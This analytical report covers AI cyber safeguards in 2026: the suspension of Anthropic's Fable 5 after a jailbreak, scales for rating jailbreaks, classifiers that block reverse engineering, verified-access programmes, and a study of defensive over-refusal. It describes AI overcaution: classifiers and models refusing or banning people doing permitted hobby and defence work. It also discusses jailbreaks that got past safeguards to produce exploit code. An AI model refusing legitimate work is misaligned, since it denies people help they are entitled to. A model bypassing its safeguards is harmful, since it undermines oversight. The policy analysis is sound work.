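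Accounts of June 12 differ. An official quoted in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) said the administration spent hours that morning trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic described a 1 p.m. call that gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat", with no further details. Just after 5 p.m., the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get a licence before letting any foreign national use either model, even inside the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone that evening.

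The government had never before used export controls to restrict an AI model. Specialists quoted in Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) doubted it had the authority, because customers use these models remotely and the regulations do not control remote access. The Wassenaar states disagree about much the same question.

On June 26, Commerce let approved organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day with a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. The classifier also blocked harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging.

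### What the government and Amazon feared

The administration was less worried about the flaws Fable had found than about the abilities its safeguards blocked. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, wrote that the jailbreak got past the barrier between the public model and the unrestricted abilities of Mythos. By his account, reported in Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026), officials asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and he refused. Sacks said that Anthropic had itself lobbied for Mythos to be regulated as a cyberweapon, and that a bypass giving access to a cyberweapon could hardly be minor.

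Anthropic's decisions partly support this argument. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75* pointed out that the company had judged the model too risky to release publicly without safeguards, so the public version was only as safe as its safeguards. A jailbreak that has so far turned up only trivial flaws may still turn up worse ones.

In his letter, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick gave a further reason, that military intelligence users in China, Russia or elsewhere might use the models. The White House also reportedly suspected that a group linked to China had already gained access to Mythos. Anthropic said officials had not raised this when they discussed the jailbreak.

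Officials did not treat other companies' models as threats, because they believed none surpassed the bar set by Mythos. One official told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that the model had to stay locked down until the government had hardened its national security systems, perhaps within weeks. By that account, the order was meant to give defenders time, as a disclosure deadline does.

Amazon declined to discuss its conversations with the government. Jassy had told Bessent that he was concerned about the cyber abilities of all the leading models, including those from other companies. When Fable returned, Amy Herzog, the security chief of Amazon's cloud business, explained the company's general reasoning in AWS's *Safely Releasing Frontier Models to Customers*. She wanted defenders to have a chance to protect their systems before adversaries gained much stronger abilities, and she thought the most important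 purpose of the safeguards was to block "deep vulnerability research". Amazon's testers had helped to improve the safeguards, and she was satisfied that the new version did not give adversaries "significant new security capabilities". This is also a marginal test, because what counts as "new" depends on what adversaries can already do.

### Anthropic's comparison with weaker models

On the day of the order, Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the technique had identified a small number of minor flaws that were already known, and that other public models could find them without a jailbreak. In its June 30 account, Anthropic acknowledged the exploit code, which the first statement had left out. It also reported that in further testing, many less capable models had found the same flaws, including its own Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's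 GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Anthropic said every model it tested could produce the same exploit demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smallest.

If those results are right, an attacker gained nothing from Fable's answers. In the formula for added harm, the chance of success would be the same with or without Fable's help, so the added harm would be zero however many people asked. Withdrawing Fable would not have kept the answers from anyone willing to use GPT-5.5, and an American order could not have withdrawn Kimi.

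Two security specialists who commented on Amazon's report also thought the government had overreacted. Katie Moussouris, who had been shown the report by Anthropic, told Axios that defenders need every AI model to be able to help them in this way. GeekWire reported that Andrew Morris of the security firm GreyNoise said Fable had found bugs in at least four programs, but that this was "still a long way from dangerous cybersecurity information". More than 80 security executives and experts signed a letter supporting Anthropic's position.

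But Sacks was worried about how much the jailbreak could unlock. Showing that weaker models find the same flaws does not settle that, because every model finds easy flaws. A better test would apply the same technique to Fable and check whether it finds flaws that only Mythos can find. Anthropic said the technique had exposed no ability unique to Mythos and had unlocked only routine defensive work inside the safety margin. It may have run such a test, but its public account does not describe one.

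Anthropic also overstated its case when it argued that recalling models over narrow jailbreaks would "essentially halt all new model deployments" across the industry. A jailbreak of a weaker model exposes only a weaker model, so a government could apply the standard only to models at the level of Mythos. Anthropic's argument about feasibility was stronger, because officials reportedly wanted safeguards that nobody could bypass, and many specialists say no developer knows how to build them.

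The new classifier is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's argument. When it blocks a request, Fable passes the request to Opus 4.8, one of the models that Anthropic said could find the same flaws. If Anthropic was right, the block prevented very little harm, and programmers had to put up with false alarms. The best defence of the change is that a wider safety margin may also stop related techniques that would have got more dangerous help from Fable.

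### Capability gain and the Log4Shell example

In July, Anthropic published a draft of a scale it had been developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners to rate jailbreaks. An assessor scores each jailbreak on four criteria and adds up the scores to reach a level from 0 to 4. Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below.

| Criterion | Low score | High score |
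|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Widely available tools or weaker models can do the same | The output matches an expert's work or greatly speeds up experts, with severe consequences if misused |
| Breadth | The technique works on a single vulnerability | It works on many targets or kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | An attack takes skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
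| Discoverability | Finding the technique takes months of specialist work, or a trusted person keeps it secret | The technique is public |

Capability gain is how much a jailbreak lets an attacker do beyond what their existing tools and information allow. It applies the idea of marginal risk to a single jailbreak, but measures only added ability, not how many people would misuse it. If the score is zero, the assessor gives the jailbreak the lowest rating without considering the other criteria.

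Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a flaw in a free logging component that a great many Java programs used. The flaw became public in December 2021 and let attackers run their own code on other people's servers. In Anthropic's example, if someone had jailbroken a model that month and got it to identify the flaw when no other tool could, they would have gained a way into systems around the world, so the jailbreak would rate as severe. If a model identified the same flaw today, the capability gain would be zero, because every scanner already detects it. The model's output is the same in both cases, but the rating changes because "the baseline moved".

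Log4Shell can still do harm despite a score of zero. Unpatched servers remain exposed, and an attacker can find them with an ordinary scanner.

The Log4Shell example is also more reassuring than many real cases would be, because once that flaw was public, defenders got patches and scanners, so disclosure didn't help only attackers. If five AI models can all find a flaw that nobody has yet reported, an attacker gains nothing from a sixth, but every user of the software is still unprotected. The flaws in Amazon's report were closer to Log4Shell, if Anthropic was right that they were already known.

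Anthropic uses the same baseline in its everyday rules, which are meant to stop Fable from finding "high-uplift" flaws, meaning flaws that other widely available models cannot easily find. The baseline is harder to apply to a request than to a finished report, because nobody knows when a search starts how obscure the flaw will be.

### Speed, scale and reliability

Two models that can both find a flaw may still differ greatly in usefulness. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one finds a particular kind of flaw in 5% of its attempts and another in 90%, and that a person needs half an hour to check each attempt. For each flaw found, the weaker model would need 20 attempts on average, or ten hours of checking, while the stronger one would need about 33 minutes of checking. Finding one flaw in each of 100 programs would therefore take about 1,000 hours of checking with the weaker model and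 56 with the stronger one. A test that measured only whether each model could find the flaws would score them equally.

Anthropic's June 30 account gives no success rates, times or costs, so it does not answer this objection for Fable. Anthropic's draft scale addresses the objection better, because it counts speeding up experts towards capability gain and deducts points if a technique produces so many false results that an expert has to sort them. IT Brief New Zealand read the draft as treating a jailbreak as severe if it materially reduces the time, expertise or resources that a harmful task requires. The draft's criteria for breadth and ease also cover much of what people mean by "scale".

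These provisions work only if the assessor measures speed at the first step. An assessor who scores capability gain as zero because another tool can eventually produce the same result never reaches the other criteria. Assessors may not lower a final rating, but they may raise it if they think the scoring understates the danger, so an assessor who notices this mistake can correct it.

The comparison also depends on the tools around each model. The consultancy Booz Allen tested 18 models on breaking into a live network, and only Mythos finished. Cheap added software then closed the gap, according to Constantin (2026), in *Booz Allen ranked 18 AI models on hacking*. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) concludes that judging models in isolation "materially understates the risk". The company sells cyber defence and has an interest in alarming results, but its finding matters to both sides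 of the argument because it makes the other models look more dangerous and Mythos less exceptional. A fair baseline would therefore pair the weaker models with the best tools an attacker can easily get.

### A baseline that developers raise themselves

Comparing each release with rivals' models invites the "risk creep" that the Frontier Model Forum described. A further problem is that a developer can also compare a release with its own models, as Anthropic did with Fable. Five of the eight models that Anthropic named as able to reproduce the exploit demonstration were its own. By releasing Opus 4.8, Anthropic had helped to create the baseline against which it later judged Fable. This did not change the result in June, because GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 could also produce the demonstration. It might change the result in another case, so an assessor could leave out the developer's own models.

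A string of zero ratings on Anthropic's scale would not show that a company's releases had added no risk since 2023. Anthropic could fairly reply that the scale is for rating jailbreaks, not for deciding whether to release a model.

The officials' approach partly avoids the problem. They tied the release of models like Mythos to the state of the government's defences, which do not improve just because a rival releases something similar. But they also set their bar at Mythos, which exempted every weaker model, however much uplift those models had provided in total. Like Anthropic, they were comparing new models with what was already available. By August, the security news site CyberScoop was reporting that cheaper, mid-tier models had also become dramatically better at hacking (Johnson, *AI's 'middle class' has gotten dramatically better at hacking*, 2026).

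### Who checked the comparison

Anthropic ran the comparison while its most capable public model was offline and the company was preparing to sell shares. The administration had been in a bitter dispute with Anthropic over military uses of its models, though Sacks denied that this had influenced the order. An outside check would have helped both Anthropic and the administration.

On June 18, four members of Congress, two from each party, asked Commerce Secretary Lutnick whether other public models had the same capability, whether his department had judged all models by the same standard, and what the results were (*Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export-control bureau, told a House committee in July that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation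 of the risks. He said the assessments came from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the department's testing body. The government does not appear to have published any comparison of Fable with other models.

CAISI's researchers tested Fable's original and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". This is useful support, because CAISI is part of the department that issued the order. But the public knows of the verdict only through Anthropic. Officials had reportedly told CAISI earlier that month to stop publishing its evaluations. The verdict is also about how hard the safeguards are to defeat, so it does not confirm that weaker models could find the same flaws.

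Other evidence about the safeguards is more mixed. According to Anthropic's own documentation for Fable, cited in *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026) from the Washington think tank CNAS, the UK's AI Security Institute developed a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and extended it to longer agent tasks within days. This does not contradict CAISI, since strong safeguards can make misuse slow and difficult without making it impossible, but it makes it more important to know what an attacker gains by getting past them.

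CNAS recommended that CAISI and the National Security Agency reproduce each reported jailbreak and its variants, then test them on models from across the industry. This would check Anthropic's comparison directly, and testing the variants would help show whether a narrow technique leads to anything worse. CNAS also proposed four criteria of its own, one of which gives a low score to abilities that are already available. So it accepted the principle behind capability gain but wanted someone other than the developer to do the scoring.

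Researchers who report jailbreaks have a similar complaint. Gleave and his co-authors write in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that developers listen to his testing organisation, FAR.AI, but dispute how serious its findings are and decide alone when to fix them. A shared scale would at least make such disputes easier to follow. Ferreira (2026) reports in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* that in November the Frontier Model Forum proposed an industry-wide scale that includes capability gain. The Forum's members are AI developers, so outside assessors will still need to apply it.

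## "Reverse Engineer Anything" and the limits on analysing binaries

Anthropic tightened Fable 5's classifiers after the June dispute because officials feared that attackers would use the model. By October 2026, similar safeguards were stopping people who wanted to improve their own gadgets. A free tool had made it easy to analyse the software inside a device with a coding agent, but some of its users soon found Claude Code switching to an older model mid-task. OpenAI restricted the accounts of others. Neither company had banned reverse engineering, but both relied on automated systems that respond to the kind of work a person is doing and can seldom determine its purpose.

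### A tool that connects agents to decompilers

A developer known as morluto wrote Reverse Engineer Anything (REA) and lets anyone use or change it. REA contains no AI model. According to *REA*, it connects an agent the user already has, such as Claude Code or Codex, to decompilers such as Ghidra and to programs that unpack firmware or read recorded network traffic. The agent decides what information to request, and REA runs the appropriate program on the user's computer and returns the recovered code with the evidence for each finding. In one demonstration, an agent reconstructed the part of an old game, DX-Ball, that shifts sounds between the left and right speakers. The new code matched the original in 3,205 test cases and compiled to the same 63 bytes.

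Many of these programs are older than REA, and a patient user could have connected them to an agent by hand. REA therefore gave people little new ability, but it saved them the set-up and showed them that such projects were possible. By October 20, it had more than 342,000 stars on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and the count has since passed 445,000. A star is a kind of bookmark, so these figures measure interest better than use.

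### Televisions, baby monitors and guitar pedals

Koebler (2026), in *‘Reverse-Engineer Anything’ Is the New Wild West of AI*, reported for 404 Media that over one October weekend dozens of people had used AI to remove advertisements and unwanted apps from their televisions. Others turned digital picture frames into calendars, removed ads from baby monitors and got broken Lululemon exercise mirrors working again. Mehta (2026), in *Fed up with ads and bloatware on your smart TV?*, put the number of people who had modified their televisions this way in the hundreds.

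The best-known project came from Gathin T., a developer in India whose parents' Xiaomi television showed an advertisement before they could reach Netflix. He gave Claude Code the model number. According to *Claude Code Stripped the Ads Off a Xiaomi TV in 90 Minutes* (Faisal, 2026), the agent found the set on the home Wi-Fi, switched off 25 of Xiaomi's software packages and wrote a new home screen. Gathin then published his method as CleanYourTV, which has tested set-ups for 107 models from 37 brands. A few thousand people used it within two days.

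This involved little reverse engineering. Android televisions have a developer mode that lets a computer on the same network list and control the installed apps, and owners can turn it on from a menu. The agent didn't have to find a flaw or gain root access. The security firm Calif also worked on a Samsung television, and its project produced an exploit for a flaw in one of Samsung's drivers. Calif's project could help someone take over another person's set, while Gathin's gives an attacker almost nothing, even though people might describe both as hacking a TV with AI.

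The main danger in CleanYourTV is to the owner. One person's television stopped working after the agent disabled a package the set needed. Faisal also warns that the developer connection is unencrypted, so any device on the same Wi-Fi could take control of the set if the owner forgets to switch the connection off. Gathin has since made the agent back up the software first, record every change and test for damage.

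Some people used similar methods to copy products. A self-described guitar pedal maker claimed to have decompiled three competitors' products in 72 hours, well enough to resell them in theory. Koebler also described AI-made clones of Microsoft Office and Adobe's design software. Mandel, Choksi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Cheap Reverse Engineering and What It Will Do* that the law generally allows reverse engineering but has relied on its difficulty to separate it from copying and theft. AI reduces that difficulty. For some products, decompiling seems to have become as quick and trivial as the scholars cited by Samuelson and Scotchmer thought it might.

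Manufacturers have responded in different ways. The maker of a cheap synthesizer, the M-Vave FM-1, released open firmware so people could modify it. A former head of AI at the games company Take-Two expects more intrusive digital locks and more streaming, because players can't decompile a game that stays on the company's servers. These disputes are about control and lost sales. The AI companies' safeguards are meant to prevent computer break-ins, but they affected many of the same people.

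### Blocked sessions and banned accounts

Koebler reported in *'Reverse Engineer Anything'* (2026) that by November 10, several people had run into "safety checks" when they asked Claude Code to reverse engineer something. "Claude is refusing to decompile anything," one wrote in REA's chat group, and others said they had the same problem. A user known as log4j, who had reverse engineered Samsung televisions with Codex, said OpenAI had banned their account for "cyber abuse". Other Codex users received warnings or had their accounts restricted after asking it to work on hardware or on their own code.

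VPNLab.io's *Codex and Claude users hit blocks on reverse engineering* (2026) adds that log4j estimated the ban cost about $500 and denied ever using the account to find or exploit vulnerabilities. Another user reported losing a four-year-old account after trying REA with Codex. Both descriptions come from the users themselves. OpenAI had not said how many people it had restricted or whether it would let them back.

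Koebler was unsure what to think of the trend in October, but by November he considered it "one of the few LLM uses genuinely worth getting excited about", because people were taking back control of devices that manufacturers had disabled or turned into spyware. He accused the AI companies of protecting other big corporations. In his view, they had ignored copyright when they collected the whole internet to build their models, but objected when customers used those models to regain control of their own devices.

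Koebler's complaint about the effect is fair, but there is little evidence about the motive. The first report of a Codex ban dates from October 12, before the weekend that made REA famous, and Claude Code users had been reporting false alarms since September. So at least some of the safeguards were in place before the craze, though the companies may have tightened them later. Matt Brown, a security researcher who uses AI to analyse devices, told Koebler that every block he had seen was in the "cyber" category. He thinks the companies set their filters strictly because they are under pressure not to help criminal hackers. If they mainly wanted to protect other corporations, they would have had more reason to stop people cloning Microsoft Office than cleaning up a television.

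Koebler also mentioned the closure of Decomp.wtf, a service for decompiling games with AI. According to VPNLab.io, the service's author closed it because the game decompilation community objected, not because of pressure from an AI company.

Tarun Gogineni, an engineer at OpenAI, had replied to the complaints on October 26. "There is no prohibition against reverse engineering with codex," he wrote on X. He called the blocks "mostly accidental", blamed "difficult decision boundaries" and said a fix was coming. A decision boundary is the line between what a classifier allows and what it flags. His post is useful evidence of what OpenAI intends, but customers can't rely on it as policy. Cornelißen (2026), in *Coding-Agenten bremsen Reverse Engineering aus* ("Coding agents slow down reverse engineering"), found no official statement from OpenAI and no change to its rules.

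If the blocks were accidental, restricting accounts was a harsh response. Any classifier judging borderline cases will make mistakes, and the harm from each mistake depends on what the company does next. A user whose request goes to an older model may get a worse answer, but one who loses an account also loses access for unrelated work. Other customers who hear about it may then avoid lawful projects.

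### How Claude's fallback works

According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation*, classifiers check every request to Claude Opus 5 and Opus 5.5. People can use both models to scan source code for vulnerabilities, assess security problems and write secure programs. But if a classifier flags a request as exploit generation, penetration testing or "binary-based vulnerability scanning", Claude may pass it to Opus 4.8, an older and less capable model. Cornelißen reports that Anthropic's November announcement of Fable 5.2 listed the same three kinds of work.

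Anthropic says that Opus 5 and 5.5 improve on Opus 4.8 "across the board" and that it set their safeguards to match. That explains why the newer models have tighter limits, but not why Anthropic lets people search source code for flaws while restricting the same search in a binary. The company's help page gives no separate reason for that difference.

Falling back to Opus 4.8 instead of refusing fits the idea of marginal risk. Anyone with a suitable account can already choose Opus 4.8, so its answer gives an attacker nothing new, and an honest user still gets some help. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an attacker succeeds 10% of the time with Opus 4.8 and 25% of the time with Opus 5.5. Passing the request to Opus 4.8 removes the extra 15 percentage points. A refusal by Opus 5.5 would achieve no more, because the attacker could switch to Opus 4.8. As in the June dispute, though, the baseline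 is one of Anthropic's own earlier models.

When a fallback happens, the user sees a notice naming the model that is answering, and the conversation stays with Opus 4.8 until the user switches back. The original request remains in the conversation, so it can trigger the classifier again after the switch. Opus 4.8 has its own safeguards and may also block the request. If users turn off automatic switching, the conversation pauses instead. Developers using Claude's API get no fallback unless they set one up.

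The classifiers check everything the model reads, including files and search results, so a person can trigger one without typing anything about security. This could be a particular problem with REA, which can report a binary's protections against attack. That information is a normal part of describing a program, but a classifier might flag it as the start of a search for flaws.

Anthropic's *Model configuration*, a guide to choosing models in Claude Code, says the Fable models' classifiers flag requests most often in cybersecurity and biology. Cornelißen quotes another passage from Claude Code's documentation that describes the switch as "expected routing for these domains, not an account flag". That should reassure owners who fear losing their accounts, as some Codex users did.

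Anthropic's billing rules suggest that its cyber classifiers raise false alarms more often than its classifiers for some other categories. When Anthropic blocks a request before Claude has begun to answer, it charges for the request if the block concerns biology, the development of advanced AI models or attempts to extract a model's reasoning, because it says false alarms are rarest in those categories. It does not charge for cyber requests blocked at the same point.

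Cornelißen found two complaints that illustrate such errors. One user was analysing a network driver for a 3D printer, and another was reverse engineering an old game with Ghidra. Neither project, as Cornelißen describes it, involved looking for a vulnerability. His claim that analysing binaries for vulnerabilities is the core of reverse engineering is too broad. Someone writing a driver needs to know which commands a chip accepts, and can often ignore whether the code that handles them is secure. Anthropic's published rule doesn't restrict this work, so the errors come from the company's classifiers, which can't always distinguish it from a search for vulnerabilities.

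### Where low-level work falls on Anthropic's list

In July, Anthropic published a longer list of what Fable 5's cyber classifiers should block. The list sorts activities by how valuable they are to attackers compared with defenders.

| Category | Examples from low-level work | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Benign | Reverse engineering malware, debugging, fixing simple or known flaws | Allow, apart from some false alarms |
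| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other models or tools can already find, testing encryption protocols for research | Allow many requests but block a large share as a safety margin |
| High-risk dual use | Developing exploits, bypassing logins, gaining higher privileges, finding flaws that other widely available models can't easily find | Block until Anthropic can better limit access to people it trusts |
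| Prohibited | Developing rootkits, bootkits or hardware implants, and evading security software | Block |
| Out of scope | Modifying games or cheating in them | Leave to other safeguards, if any apply |

A rootkit hides an intruder inside an operating system, and a bootkit does the same from the software that starts the computer. Anthropic says everything in the prohibited category offers attackers much more than it offers defenders, though it accepts that defenders regularly use some of these techniques.

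The benign category shows that Anthropic doesn't regard reading a binary as dangerous in itself. An analyst who takes apart malware uses much the same tools and skills as a hobbyist who takes apart a router's firmware. Anthropic approves of malware analysis because people normally do it to detect an attack or recover from one. Judging by purpose avoids the mistake of the Wassenaar definition, which described a technique that attackers and defenders share, but it leaves the classifier to infer the purpose. Someone who asks what a piece of malware does may be a defender, or may be its author looking for a bug, and the list prohibits debugging malware.

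The list has no entry for ordinary reverse engineering, such as reading a product's firmware, writing a driver or diagnosing a machine that won't start. Writing a driver probably belongs with debugging and other benign programming. Gaining root access to one's own television seems to count as high-risk because it involves gaining privileges by unexpected means, even though an American copyright exemption lets owners jailbreak smart televisions. The browser exploit for the abandoned Portal would be high-risk too. Anthropic also puts bug bounty work in this category, although the software's maker has invited it.

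Who owns a device can matter more than how someone modifies it. Firmware that keeps a webcam's light off while it records is a harmless experiment when someone installs it on their own webcam, but an implant when they install it on someone else's. The code would be the same in both cases, so Anthropic's list can separate them only if the classifier has information about whose webcam the firmware is for.

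The classifiers also don't always follow the list. Game modding is out of scope, yet the person studying an old game with Ghidra reported a false alarm. This doesn't prove that Anthropic broke its own rule, because the list concerns Fable 5 and the company may have changed its classifiers since July. But it means a hobbyist can't tell from the list alone whether a project will go through.

### For and against a separate rule for binaries

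People who have a program's source code often own or maintain it, so having the source is some evidence that they are allowed to look for its flaws. They can also fix what they find. Someone with only the binary can usually only report a flaw to the maker and wait for a fix, or exploit it.

The best argument for the rule is that it gives the makers of closed products an advantage. Normally only the maker has the source code, so its engineers can search it with Opus 5.5, while outsiders who examine the binary get Opus 4.8. This could let the maker find and fix flaws first, which matters because attackers often target such products, as Vals AI's count of exploited vulnerabilities showed.

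It is also dangerous that anyone can read firmware in an evening. The security professional who had Claude examine five devices found ways to install altered firmware on several of them. TechRadar's *Amazon security engineer hacks PC accessories with Claude Opus* reports that the engineer wanted better control of the devices but admitted that the result "scares me". The engineer used Opus 5, which the binary rule covers, so the rule seems to allow a good deal of firmware analysis.

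Access to source code is much weaker evidence of ownership when the software is open source. Anyone can download the Linux kernel's source code and search it with the newest model, whether they maintain the kernel or want to attack it. The rule therefore gives little protection to some of the most widely used software. Anthropic can reasonably reply that many people can also fix open-source code, but this defence concerns who benefits from the search rather than who owns the program.

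The maker's advantage disappears when a device is abandoned, because no engineer is searching the source code for flaws. The people who still use the device have only the binary, and if they can't look for flaws in it, attackers may be the only people who do. A hospital that wants to check a device before buying it may also have only the binary, because the manufacturer may refuse to share the source code. Independent researchers, who find many of the flaws that makers miss, usually start with a binary too.

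The distinction is also less clear than it sounds, because a decompiler's output resembles source code and tools such as REA give that text to the model directly. The classifier has to either identify where the text came from or treat all unfamiliar code as suspect.

A rule can sensibly single out riskier requests and still affect mostly innocent people. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that one in 10,000 people who ask Claude to scan source code means harm, compared with one in 500 who ask it to scan a binary. A binary request would then be 20 times as likely to come from an attacker, but 499 of every 500 people making one would be honest. Whether the rule is worthwhile depends on how much harm the one attacker could do with the newer model and how much the other 499 people lose by using the older one.

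On balance, the rule is defensible when a person wants a leading model to search a current product for vulnerabilities. Attackers gain the most from that kind of search, the maker can do the same search with better information, and the fallback still gives honest users some help. The case for the rule is much weaker for abandoned products. It hardly applies to someone who only wants to know how a device works, and a classifier that blocks this person blocks more than the rule covers.

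### Verified access at Anthropic

The AI companies' main answer to these problems is verified access, which loosens restrictions for people who have proved who they are and what work they do. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (February 2026) explains that a request to "find vulnerabilities in my code" could come from someone who plans to fix the code or from someone who plans to attack it. When the request doesn't show the person's intent, the company can consider their identity and work.

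Anthropic reorganised its programme on October 6. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* describes three tiers, all of which require a paid account.

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work covered | Incident response, malware analysis, assessing and confirming vulnerabilities | Authorised penetration testing, exploit development | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids |
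| Who may apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations only | Organisations only |
| Approved users | No default limit for organisations, one person for an individual approval | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target time for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, but currently longer because of demand | None |

Individuals must show a physical government photo ID, such as a passport, and Anthropic may ask for a live selfie. An organisation also gives its legal name, address and registration number. Applicants for Red Team Access need further proof. An established testing firm can show a professional accreditation or recent public credit for finding a vulnerability, and a company's own testing team can offer certificates or a redacted report. Anthropic reviews every application for Specialized Access with the US government.

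The programme requires Anthropic to retain participants' data to look for misuse, although organisations that already have an exemption for the Fable or Mythos models may keep that exemption for internal work. From December 15, 2026, Defense Access will also require a login method that resists phishing and will no longer allow long-lived access keys for software. These account rules make sense because a stolen account with fewer restrictions would be valuable to an attacker.

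Every tier now includes Mythos models. An individual who passes the identity check can therefore use a successor to the model that Anthropic gave only to a small group of trusted organisations in June. Anthropic still adjusts the safeguards to the tier, so this person does not get everything a professional testing team gets. But access has widened a lot in six months, which makes the quality of the identity check more important.

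A passport confirms who someone is but doesn't show what they will do with a flaw. Someone who has shown their passport may still hesitate to commit a crime that investigators could trace back to them. Data retention also helps because Anthropic can review what an approved user asked for and withdraw access if it finds a violation.

### Trusted Access and Daybreak at OpenAI

In April 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 trained for defensive security and made less likely to refuse. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers*, the model let professionals examine a binary for malware and vulnerabilities without the source code. Individuals could verify their identity online, but only people in the highest tiers of OpenAI's programme got this model. OpenAI began with a limited group of vetted organisations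 and researchers, and warned that its most permissive models might be unavailable to customers who did not want it to keep their data.

OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) extended some of this to a general-purpose model in May. GPT-5.5 would refuse approved defenders less often when they reverse engineered binaries, analysed malware or checked patches. OpenAI illustrated the three levels of access with a flaw that was already public. Ordinary GPT-5.5 declined to write an exploit for it and offered to help detect vulnerable versions instead. The version for approved defenders wrote the exploit but would not test it on a live system. GPT-5.5-Cyber, which is for specialised testers, would also run that test.

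These levels fairly closely match the stages between understanding a product and harming someone. OpenAI allows more people to prove a flaw than to use the proof on a running system, where a mistake about permission would do immediate damage. By design, GPT-5.5-Cyber was no more capable than GPT-5.5. OpenAI had mainly trained it to accept more requests, so users who passed the checks gained permission rather than a more skilled model.

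OpenAI now offers this access under the name Daybreak. OpenAI's *Frontier intelligence for cybersecurity* describes Daybreak Blue as access to general-purpose models, with fewer unnecessary refusals, for defensive work such as reviewing code and investigating vulnerabilities. Daybreak Red requires additional verification and offers specialised models for authorised exploit development and penetration testing. OpenAI gives no waiting times for either, and its description of Blue doesn't mention binaries.

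Gogineni's statement is compatible with all this, because OpenAI can permit everyone to reverse engineer software and still let its classifiers interrupt unverified customers more often than approved ones. But it was probably little comfort to log4j that the activity that led to the ban was permitted.

### A hobbyist with one device

Neither company has a category for someone who owns one device and wants it to work better. Anthropic describes its programme as a way for "verified security professionals" to do advanced work, though it accepts independent researchers, open-source maintainers and bug bounty hunters as individuals. Vladimir Varankin, who wrote the FreeBSD Wi-Fi driver, could perhaps apply as an open-source maintainer. Applicants also have to describe their security work, and the owner of a broken exercise mirror has none.

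Approval might not be enough for an owner locked out of a device. The person who wanted to turn a Portal into a cat toy needed a chain of exploits, but only Anthropic's Red Team Access covers exploit development, and it is closed to individuals. Defense Access might let the owner confirm that a known flaw affects the Portal, but it probably wouldn't cover developing an exploit for it.

Small repair businesses fit only slightly better. SPS, the workshop that serviced the Polish trains, could have applied to Anthropic as an organisation. But finding out why a train won't start is not obviously security work. If Anthropic did treat it as security work, SPS would need a second approval, because the basic one covers an organisation's own products and systems, not security work for its customers. Anthropic's target for that approval is about a week, while SPS faced penalties for every day of delay.

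The checks are also a bigger burden, relative to the job, for a hobbyist than for a professional. An independent researcher who analyses malware for a living can show a passport once and wait about two days for Defense Access that they will use all year. Someone who wants to spend an evening on a picture frame may decide that it isn't worth handing over identity documents and letting Anthropic keep a record of the work. Many hobbyists never needed special access, since the work they want done isn't on any list of dangerous uses.

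A tier for owners would need a different kind of evidence, such as a receipt or a photograph of the device. This could show that the person has a right to alter a router, for example, but an attacker can buy the same model and get a receipt too. Proof of ownership would therefore justify help with understanding and changing that device more easily than help with an exploit that works on every device of the same model.

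Brown has chosen to avoid the companies' checks. He is buying hardware to run open-weight models himself because, he says, the big companies' rules "will randomly change without warning on the same model". He recently used one such model, GLM 5.3, to find hidden Bluetooth commands in a gas monitor on his propane tank. Running these models himself takes a powerful computer and some skill, so this approach suits a professional researcher or a competent attacker much better than most television owners.

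## How models answer defenders, and criteria for judging a request

Network defenders also complain that AI models refuse them. They study attackers' programs, look for flaws in their own systems and sometimes write exploits to check that a patch works, so their requests often look like an attacker's. AI companies have known about this problem for some time. OpenAI's *Addendum to o3 and o4-mini system card* (2025), the safety report for its coding agent Codex, warned that measures against malware should not needlessly obstruct legitimate work that uses similar techniques, "such as low-level kernel engineering". Such work can resemble malware development because most drivers run inside the kernel, where many rootkits also hide.

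OpenAI reported that the model behind Codex refused 97% of requests in a large, computer-generated malware test and 98% in a smaller set chosen by its policy experts. OpenAI treated a higher refusal rate as better in both, although the larger test included ambiguous requests. It did not report how often the model wrongly refused people writing drivers.

### Real requests from a defence contest

*Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers at Scale AI, measured wrongful refusals in 2,390 requests from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, a US contest in which student teams protect live systems while professionals attack them. The contest permits this work, so the researchers counted every refusal as a mistake. The answers came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Meta's open-weight Llama 3.3.

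A program searched each answer for typical refusal phrases, such as statements that the model couldn't help or that a request broke its guidelines. Flat refusals, polite deflections and vague answers all counted. By this measure, the models refused 291 requests, or 12.2%. Claude refused 19.5%, GPT-4o 10.2% and Llama 6.6%.

The refusal rate was highest, at 43.8%, for system hardening (changing a computer's settings to make it harder to attack). It was 34.3% for malware analysis, 22.7% for vulnerability assessment and 18.9% for incident response. The models refused no requests to analyse logs. Campbell and colleagues also counted any request that mentioned reverse engineering or decompiling as malware analysis, so the rate for that category is the study's closest measure of how models respond to the kind of work hobbyists and repairers do.

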